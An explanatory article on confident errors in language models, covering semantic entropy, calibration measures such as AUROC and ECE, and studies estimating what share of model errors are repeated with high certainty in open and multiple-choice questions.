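# Confident errors in language models and the limits of uncertainty monitoring

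## What is a confident error, and how is a model's certainty measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers by predicting text one small piece at a time, and some of those answers are false. To catch false answers, researchers often start with the model's uncertainty, assuming that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. That assumption fails for confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives with high certainty. What counts as high always depends on a stated measure and cut-off.

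Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, repeatedly asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The reference answer is that it transfers lipids, the fatty molecules that make up cell membranes. The model linked the protein to a pathway that controls cell growth in one run, to cell migration in another, and to the exchange of genetic material when egg and sperm cells form in a third. A model that named the growth pathway on every run would be just as wrong, but a user who repeated the question as a test would get the same answer every time, and software that checks for disagreement would find none.

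### How a model samples answers

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word, often three or four characters long. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. Two samples for the same question can differ only because the random draws came out differently.

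A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the program draws each token. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, nothing changes at T = 1. The more likely token drops to 0.67 at T = 2, rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5, and passes 0.99999 at T = 0.1. At T = 0, the program always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

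The result of a repeated-sampling test depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses, since a low enough temperature makes almost any model look consistent. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tried several temperatures on the TriviaQA question set. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and 0.5 worked best for telling wrong answers from right ones. A year later, Farquhar and Kossen's team used 1.0 and found that the sampling details made little difference, so the best setting is still unsettled. Users of some commercial models can't set the temperature at all. According to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejects temperature settings, so outsiders must use the provider's default.

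### Three measures of certainty

Most methods for scoring a model's certainty belong to three families. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use the agreement between samples, and four use the model's stated confidence.

Measuring certainty by token probability requires only one answer from the model. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Thirty tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.21, even though the model gave every one of them a high probability. To correct for length, researchers often use the geometric mean instead (the nth root of the product, for n tokens), which is 0.88 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. Kuhn and colleagues say this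 correction has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. For example, the prompt in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) contains the question and the model's answer and requests a probability that the answer is correct. This method takes little computation and works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence tends to be too high, according to evidence cited in both *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A hybrid method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, so it also requires access to token probabilities.

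A third family of measures uses agreement between samples. The simplest version is the share of samples that match the most common answer, so if six of ten samples agree, the score is 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this score to train models to report their confidence better. It cites earlier work in which agreement separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did.

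These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model whose token-level uncertainty was practically zero on a multiple-choice question even though its five sampled answers differed. Conversely, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample and still assign its tokens a low probability. A count of confident errors is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

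Limited access to a model further narrows the choice of measures. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through the vendors' public interfaces, and had to drop every method that needs token probabilities or the model's internal activations. The provider of Astra, the larger model tested in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), returns an error when a user requests token probabilities. For models like these, an outside monitor can use little besides stated confidence and agreement.

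### Semantic entropy, step by step

Agreement is easy to count when answers are single letters or numbers. When they are sentences, a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is 0.94 for these three strings. It would be the same if the answers were "Paris", "Rome" and "London", although the model would be far less certain which city is the capital. Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

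Semantic entropy is entropy over meanings. To calculate it, a program first sorts K sampled answers to one question into meaning clusters, which are groups of answers that say the same thing. The usual test is two-way entailment, which puts two answers in the same cluster if each one, read as a reply to the question, implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test, but "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" fail because the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer one.

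A second language model usually compares the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models it was checking. Checked against their own labels for 300 answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage.

The last step takes p, the share of samples in each cluster, and computes

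H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the meaning clusters. The original method weights each sample by its token probability. The version with plain counts, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs nothing but the text of the answers, and they found that it performed about as well.

Suppose that, of five sampled answers to the stard10 question, three name the growth pathway, one names cell migration and one names genetic exchange. The clusters' shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, they contribute 0.31, 0.32 and 0.32, so H = 0.95. If all five answers name the growth pathway, there is one cluster with p = 1, and H = 0 because log 1 = 0. H would also be 0 if all five gave the correct function, because the formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true.

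| How five samples split | Share giving the commonest answer | Semantic entropy H | H ÷ log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1 |

The last column is a normalised form that Pishehvar and colleagues use to put results with different numbers of samples on one scale. The table also shows that entropy can distinguish results with the same simple agreement score, such as 3–2 and 3–1–1, which both score 0.6.

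A few samples give only a rough estimate of a model's certainty. If a model produces one answer 90% of the time and a conflicting one otherwise, five samples will all agree in 59% of trials (0.9 to the fifth power) and ten samples in 35%. H can therefore be zero even when the model would sometimes give a conflicting answer.

The clustering can go wrong as well. When asked about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the program put them in separate clusters, so the entropy came out high. Merging different answers matters more for confident errors, because it lowers the entropy and can make a divided set of samples look unanimous. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group OATML, gives the example of a question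 about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

In studies of monitoring, the phrase "low-entropy cluster" can refer to a meaning cluster, which contains answers to a single question, or to a group of many questions. Suppose a researcher samples five answers to each of 1,000 questions. The answers to each question form between one and five meaning clusters. The low-entropy group is the set of questions whose semantic entropy falls below a chosen cut-off.

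Which questions fall into that group depends on the number of samples as well as the cut-off. With five samples, the lowest possible value of H above 0 is 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.4 includes only questions on which all five answers agree. With ten samples, a 9–1 split gives H = 0.33, so the same cut-off also includes questions on which one answer differs from the other nine.

### Judging a certainty score

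A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful for finding errors. Calibration means that confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers, so about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but the score doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

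AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model answers five questions. The three right answers have semantic entropies of 0, 0 and 0.50, and the two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0. The wrong answer at 0.95 ranks above all three right answers, which adds 3 to the count. The wrong answer at 0 is a confident error, and because entropy can't be negative, it can at best tie with a right answer. It ties with two and ranks below the third, which adds 1. There are six pairs of wrong and right answers, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

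A high AUROC can also mislead, because hard questions tend to produce both disagreement and mistakes. Pishehvar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.871 with a count-based semantic entropy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where it clearly beat a baseline based on question difficulty. They got a similarly strong result on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule using only the number of digits and operations in the question did almost exactly as well.

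Developers mostly use these scores to decide when a system should hold back an answer. An uncertainty monitor flags or withholds answers when the model's measured uncertainty is high. Declining to answer is called abstention, and answering only when a risk score is below a threshold is called selective prediction. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a monitor withholds the 20 answers with the highest entropy, 15 of which are wrong. Of the remaining 80 answers, 65 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 81%. The monitor misses the other 15 errors because their entropy is lower.

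Models can abstain on their own by replying "I don't know". *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that these replies also have low entropy, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them from confident answers. Farquhar and colleagues encountered this problem with GPT-4, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "not available".

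In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of the given options and cannot decline to answer. Even a pure guess among four options produces a definite letter and is right a quarter of the time. When the model answers the same question repeatedly, the entropy of its picks, called vote entropy, can be calculated without sorting the answers by meaning.

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, rather than the text of its answer, to predict whether the answer is right. The activations are long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes the question and answer. Researchers train the probe on activations recorded from many answers they have already marked right or wrong. This requires access to the inside of the model.

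### The 2024 study and its limits

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in June 2024. They tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths problems. Where a dataset included passages containing the answers, they left the passages out because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. They calculated the entropy for each question from ten answers sampled at temperature 1. They then took a separate answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and used GPT-4 to check it against the reference answer.

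Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a correctness probe. Its advantage was steady across model families and sizes, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. The probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

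The team also tested longer text by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and splitting these into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled new answers, and averaged the entropies. The count-based version again had a higher AUROC than the alternatives. These models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how often current systems err.

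Farquhar and colleagues restricted their method to detecting what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct variant of a protein on one run and a different variant on the next. The researchers excluded systematic failures of reasoning, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception. They think these errors have different causes and need separate treatment.

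Farquhar stated this limit in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are those where a system is confident and systematic. Later work has run into the same limit. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a detector of uncertainty, not incorrectness. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues call the extreme case, where every sample gives a wrong answer with the same meaning, a "self-consistent error".

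The 2024 results do not show how large the excluded part was, because the AUROC figures combine arbitrary and consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary errors were a main kind from the probe's lower score, since the probe could in principle detect consistent errors as well. This inference is rather indirect. The probe was a simple classifier trained on 400 questions from each dataset, and it may have scored lower because it was weak.

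In the 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On the CoQA questions that the model got wrong, the ten answers had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings. Each set of answers has at least one meaning, so at most 77% of these sets can have had two or more, and at least 23% must have had exactly one. This lower bound is rough. Any errors in the clustering would affect it, and OATML later reported software bugs that had made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

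## What share of wrong answers in open questions are confident?

The early studies of semantic entropy did not establish how often a model repeats one mistake in every sample. Tan and colleagues measured this in nine open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. On TriviaQA, the smallest model repeated about 5% of its wrong answers in every sample, and the largest Llama model repeated 32%.

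### Repeated errors by model size

The researchers first took each model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 70B compared this answer with the reference and marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers dropped the refusals. For every incorrect answer they then drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to test whether the answers meant the same thing. If g is the greedy answer and r₁ to r₁₅ are the samples, g is a self-consistent error when it is wrong and

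r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ g

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". One of their examples is a question about the lightest of the widely used structural metals. The reference answer is magnesium, and the model always answers aluminium. If even one of the 15 samples had named another metal, the researchers would have classed the error as inconsistent.

The paper prints exact counts for TriviaQA, and the shares in the last column follow from them.

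| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 20.7% |
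| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent errors fall markedly as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay about level or even increase. A chart of the SciQ results has the same pattern. On TriviaQA the conclusion holds if you compare the smallest model in each family with the largest, but most of the increase comes early. Between Llama 8B and 70B, self-consistent errors fell by 21%. Inconsistent errors fell by 54% over the same step, so the self-consistent share still went up. (A later section works out why this share tends to rise with accuracy.)

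The count for Qwen2.5 7B is uncertain. The paper gives 6,531 self-consistent errors in its chart of TriviaQA results, but 4,638 when comparing the model's errors with those of other models. With the lower number, the Qwen counts are almost flat from 7B upwards, and the 7B model's share drops from 19% to about 14%.

The sampling settings matter much more. As the researchers added samples, the number of self-consistent errors fell steeply at first and levelled off after about ten, so a study with only three or four samples would report many more of them. Temperature also has a large effect. In the earlier two-token example, a one-word wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and 0.94 at temperature 0.5, so 15 samples will all give that answer in less than 4% of trials at temperature 1 and in 40% at 0.5. The shares in the table would probably be lower if Tan and colleagues had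 sampled at temperature 1, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

Two features of the test, however, lower the measured share of confident errors. An error counts as confident only if all 15 samples agree, so an answer repeated in 14 of them doesn't count, although most people would call the model confident. A single failure to match a short and a long version of the same answer also puts an error in the inconsistent group.

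Faulty reference answers could inflate the shares. If a reference answer is outdated or mistaken, a model that gives the correct answer in every sample will be marked as making a self-consistent error. Such cases would make up a larger part of an accurate model's errors, because it makes fewer real mistakes. The marking itself looks sound, since Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the automatic marks by hand and disagreed with only one.

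### Other names and other cut-offs

Several groups have described much the same errors under different names. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) separates "stubborn" hallucinations, where the model keeps giving the same incorrect fact, from "transient" ones, where it lacks the knowledge and gives varied answers. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls the repeated errors "ghosts" and the changing ones "flickering". It compares runs that differ only in random seed and finds that the repeated errors vary from model to model and are harder to detect, both by comparing runs and by using a signal from within a single run.

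*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines confident errors by a threshold instead of unanimity. It estimates how strongly a model believes each of its false answers, for example from its token probabilities, and counts an answer as a delusion if the estimate exceeds a chosen value. The share of delusions therefore depends on that value as well as on the model's answers. A percentage from a study like this can't be compared with one from Tan and colleagues without allowing for the different measure.

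### How well existing detectors find repeated errors

Tan and colleagues next tested whether the usual error detectors could find self-consistent errors. For each of four models, they built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two question sets, with the lowest and highest of the eight scores in brackets.

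| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
| Average token probability | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| P(True) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) |

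Semantic entropy is nearly the best detector of inconsistent errors but the worst for self-consistent ones, where it does no better than guessing. Part of this gap comes from how the test was designed. The researchers classed errors as self-consistent when all the samples agreed, so nearly all of these errors will have an entropy at or near zero.

If every wrong answer in a test set has zero entropy, the AUROC can't be above 0.5, because no wrong answer can have higher entropy than a right one. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the wrong answers tie with those and rank below the other 10%, so the AUROC is 0.45. A few of the published scores are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the entropy score and the groups were based on different samples, or because the score also used token probabilities.

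The same selection raises semantic entropy's score on the other test set, from which the researchers had removed every error with unanimous samples. Its score on a natural mixture of errors lies between the two. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC is 0.52 on self-consistent errors, which are 21% of the total, and 0.92 on the rest. Weighting these scores by their shares gives a respectable AUROC of about 0.84, even though the detector is barely better than chance on a fifth of the errors.

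The detectors that don't compare samples give better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to find, because selecting errors for consistency doesn't fix these detectors' scores in advance. Average token probability is a partial exception, since an answer that a model repeats 15 times will usually also have a high probability. P(True) and the probes depend less directly on agreement, and their scores also fall by between 0.10 and 0.14 on average. But a probe trained on the same kind of questions averages 0.81, so the model's activations contain some information about these errors. Tan and colleagues raised the scores further by adding a probe on a second model.

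### Stated confidence in newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. Some of the evidence on more recent commercial models comes from the confidence they state. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to answer questions and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "absolute certainty". The questions came from GSM8K, where the model must work out a number, and from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model answered at temperature 0.

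Gemini 3.1 Pro reported complete certainty (a confidence of 100) on 68.4% of the items, and 21% of those answers were wrong.

That 21% is the error rate among confident answers, not the share of errors that are confident, which also depends on how many of the other answers are wrong. Out of 100 questions, Gemini would give about 68 answers at 100% confidence, and about 14 of them would be wrong. If it made two mistakes on the other 32 questions, 14 of its 16 errors would be confident, or 88%. If it made 24 mistakes there, the share would be 14 out of 38, or 37%.

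Dai and Wang's results for the separate question sets include overall accuracy, which is needed to calculate the share of wrong answers that were confident. On GSM8K, the only set with open answers, Gemini reported a confidence of 100 on 69.2% of problems and got 79% of those right, so 14.5% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 100. Its overall accuracy was 75%, so 25% of its answers were wrong, and 58% of those wrong answers (14.5/25) had a stated confidence of 100. The same calculation gives 62% on MMLU and 58% on TruthfulQA. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model that also tended to report 100, the share on GSM8K is 43%.

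These shares are rough because some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. On GSM8K, Gemini would have stated a confidence of 100 for 73% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. With that much overlap at the top of the scale, its AUROC could be at most 0.63, even if its stated confidence ranked all the remaining answers perfectly. The limit is 0.64 on TruthfulQA and lower on MMLU, yet the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini across the three sets. At least one published figure must be wrong, or the AUROC calculation must involve an unusual treatment of ties. An accuracy of 75% is also surprisingly low for a 2026 model on school maths.

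A second difficulty is that models use only a few of the 101 possible numbers. For every model tested, the three most common values made up at least 78% of its reports. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B most often chose 95, and the two Llama 4 models most often chose 90. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 on 42.1% of items and was right on 85% of those. A cut-off of 100 would therefore count few of its errors as confident, while a cut-off of 95 would count many more.

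The scale also affects the result. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence, the confidence ratings still clustered near the top. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the usual 0 to 100. They suggest that models pick round numbers partly because those numbers are common in their training text. If so, a stated confidence of 100 is weaker evidence of certainty than getting the same answer in 15 samples.

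### Agreement and accuracy in commercial models

Repeated sampling avoids these problems with self-reports. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many fields) and PopQA (questions about often obscure people and things). GPT-5.4 grouped answers that had the same meaning. The answer in the largest group counts as the model's answer, and the confidence score is the share of samples in that group.

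This score is slightly too high because it uses the same samples to choose the most common answer and to measure how often that answer appears. If a model gives two answers equally often, for example, chance will usually put one ahead in 50 samples, and the leading answer will make up about 56% of them on average, although its true share is 50%. To correct for this, the researchers also picked the most common answer from 25 samples and measured how often it appeared in the other 25, averaging over ten random splits.

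They then compared confidence with accuracy, using a method they call Sem-ECE. ECE stands for expected calibration error. The program sorts the questions into ten bands by confidence and, in each band, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of questions in band b and N is the total. A value of 0 means perfect calibration. The table gives results for two of the three question sets, using the corrected confidence score.

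| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.18 | 10% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.17 | 15% | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.35 | 7% | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.51 | 5% | 0.67 |

On the expert questions, all five models' repeated answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right. The models' stated confidence was usually an even worse guide to accuracy. The corrected agreement score had the lowest calibration error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence did best in the other three (Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA).

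For one case, Wang and colleagues give enough detail to calculate a minimum share of wrong answers that were confident, which an ECE alone doesn't provide. On SimpleQA, Claude's average agreement (by the uncorrected score) was 0.835 and its accuracy was 0.482. Even if every right answer had perfect agreement, the right answers would contribute only 0.482 to that average. The wrong answers, which were 0.518 of the total, must have contributed at least the remaining 0.353, so their average agreement was at least 0.68. For that average to be so high, at least 36% of the wrong answers must have matched half or more of the 50 samples. The real share could be a lot higher.

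Some of these may be repeated refusals, because the experiment's setup doesn't mention treating them separately. Tan and colleagues removed refusals before they counted. Agreement among half of the samples is also a much weaker cut-off than unanimity. The 36% therefore doesn't show that Claude repeats more of its errors than the older Llama and Qwen models.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides evidence on the GPT-6 generation from a related task, judging whether text contains a hallucination. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol made more errors in the highest confidence band than in any other, and this pattern was stronger for Sol. Their correct decisions were also most numerous in that band. For another model, clef, only 10% of errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more. These results may not carry over to open questions, because judging someone else's text is easier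 to score and leaves the model fewer ways to be wrong. They do suggest that newer models can still differ widely in how confident their errors are.

### The figures side by side

The entries marked "calculated" were calculated from numbers in the studies. Most of the figures are shares of all wrong answers, but the measures and cut-offs differ too much to rank the models.

| Source | Models and questions | Measure and cut-off | Denominator | Figure |
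|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1B to 70B, TriviaQA | All 15 samples match the greedy answer, temperature 0.5 | All wrong answers | 5% to 32% (calculated) |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 72B, TriviaQA | All 15 samples match the greedy answer, temperature 0.5 | All wrong answers | 7% to 29% (calculated) |
| Dai and Wang | Gemini 3.1 Pro, three question sets | Stated confidence of 100 | Answers with a stated 100 | 21% wrong |
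| Dai and Wang | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GSM8K | Stated confidence of 100 | All wrong answers | About 58% (calculated) |
| Dai and Wang | Qwen3-30B, GSM8K | Stated confidence of 100 | All wrong answers | About 43% (calculated) |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | At least half of 50 samples agree | All wrong answers, possibly including refusals | At least 36% (calculated) |
| *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* | clef, judging hallucinations | Confidence of 0.9 or more | All wrong decisions | 10% |

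## How confident are models when they choose wrongly among fixed options?

When Tan and colleagues tested open questions, the largest Llama and Qwen models repeated about 30% of their wrong answers in every sample. The share can be much higher when a model chooses from a list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested GPT-4.1 on hard science questions with four options each. The published figures imply that about 71% of the model's errors were on questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. That cut-off is looser than the unanimity Tan and colleagues measured, and the share was below half for a smaller model in Ding's study.

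### Counting votes instead of meanings

In a forced-choice test, the options replace the meaning clusters. Vote entropy uses the same formula as semantic entropy, but p is the share of sampled answers that match each option. With m options, vote entropy is at most log m.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The question came from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The right ending was B. Five samples picked D, A, B, D and C, so D had a share of 0.4 and the other three letters had 0.2 each. With base-2 logarithms, which give the result in bits,

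H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits

Five votes can't be split more evenly among four letters than 2-1-1-1, so this entropy of 1.92 bits is the highest that five samples can produce, just under the 2-bit limit for four options. The picks look like guesses, which fits the model's 24% accuracy on this test.

When the model gave its single answer, D, the token entropy was 0.000 bits. A monitor based on token probabilities would have accepted the answer, while one based on votes would have flagged it. But the entropy is hard to reconcile with the vote split. Mudgal reports that tokens in such short answers had probabilities above 0.999. If D had a probability of 0.999 on every draw, three of five samples would pick other letters about once in a hundred million trials. The two measurements probably come from different settings or different stretches of text, so the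 example is better as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence about token probabilities.

Mudgal also found the opposite problem in Gemma 3 1B, which had near-zero vote entropy on all five tests but answered only 40% to 65% of the questions correctly. Most of its errors must therefore have had low vote entropy, but Mudgal doesn't count these errors, and each test had at most 50 questions.

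Fixed options can make a model look more certain than it would in an open question. When a model doesn't know the answer to an open question, it can give many different wrong ones, so its samples tend to scatter. With four options there are only three wrong answers, so a model with a modest preference for one of them can choose it in most of its samples. In Ding's results, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up an average of 46% of its samples on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 89% on the four-option science questions. This comparison is rough because the maths problems were also harder for the model (17% right, against 48%), so the options explain only part of the gap.

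When the options are fixed, a model that would have replied "I don't know" must pick one. If it picks at random, the vote entropy will usually be high, because five random picks among four options all agree only 0.4% of the time. If it defaults to a pattern, such as favouring one position in the list, the entropy will be low. A wrong answer repeated for this reason counts as a confident error, even though the repetition has nothing to do with the subject of the question.

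### The share of errors with high agreement

For Ding's data, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The science questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each. Ding counts agreement as high when at least 40 of the 50 samples give the same option. At exactly 40, the vote entropy is between 0.50 and 0.72 using natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.39.

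For GPT-4.1, 71% of the wrong answers had high agreement. The paper doesn't state this share, but it can be calculated from the paper's figures. 77% of answers had high agreement, 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong, and 52% of all answers were wrong, which gives 0.77 × 0.48 / 0.52, or 71%.

| Model and prompt | Wrong overall | Answers with high agreement | Wrong among those | Share of errors with high agreement (calculated) |
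|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, plain prompt | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt (three groups of runs) | 48–49% | 59–67% | 36–43% | 47–59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

Most of GPT-4.1's errors were confident, while the share of confident errors for the mini model was above or below half depending on the run and the prompt. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the mini model's but no more accurate.

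A small follow-up with Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar result. Ding asked the model 48 of the questions ten times each but could not set the temperature. The published percentages correspond to 20 errors overall, 15 of them among the 42 questions with high agreement. That is 75% of the errors, though with so few errors the true share could be quite different.

Chance and wording don't explain all of GPT-4.1's confident errors. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran the model got a confidently wrong result, even under a stricter definition in which at most 30% of the samples could be right. Some of these errors may come from faults in the test, since Ding notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the models consistently answered against the official key.

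*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time. It focused mainly on Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The 1,700 questions came from graduate-level tests and law exams and had 4 to 32 options each. The researchers sent each question eight times with the options in the same order. The two versions of Jev gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 37.5% and 39.3% of the questions. About half of their answers were wrong, so between 75% and 80% of their errors were unanimous.

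Repeated answers measure a model's certainty only if they could have differed. Song and colleagues also tested twelve imitations of Jev, always taking the option with the highest probability. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, chose the same option in all eight requests on every question, so all 887 of its errors counted as confident by this test. But without random sampling, it would have repeated an option with a probability of 0.3 as consistently as one with a probability of 0.99.

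### What happens when the options move

In a harder test, Song and colleagues presented each question with its options in the original order, in reverse, and in six random orders, and checked whether the model still chose the same content. The unanimous errors of the two Jev versions dropped to 21–22% of all questions, or about 43–45% of their errors. Close to half of the errors that had looked perfectly stable therefore depended on the order of the options.

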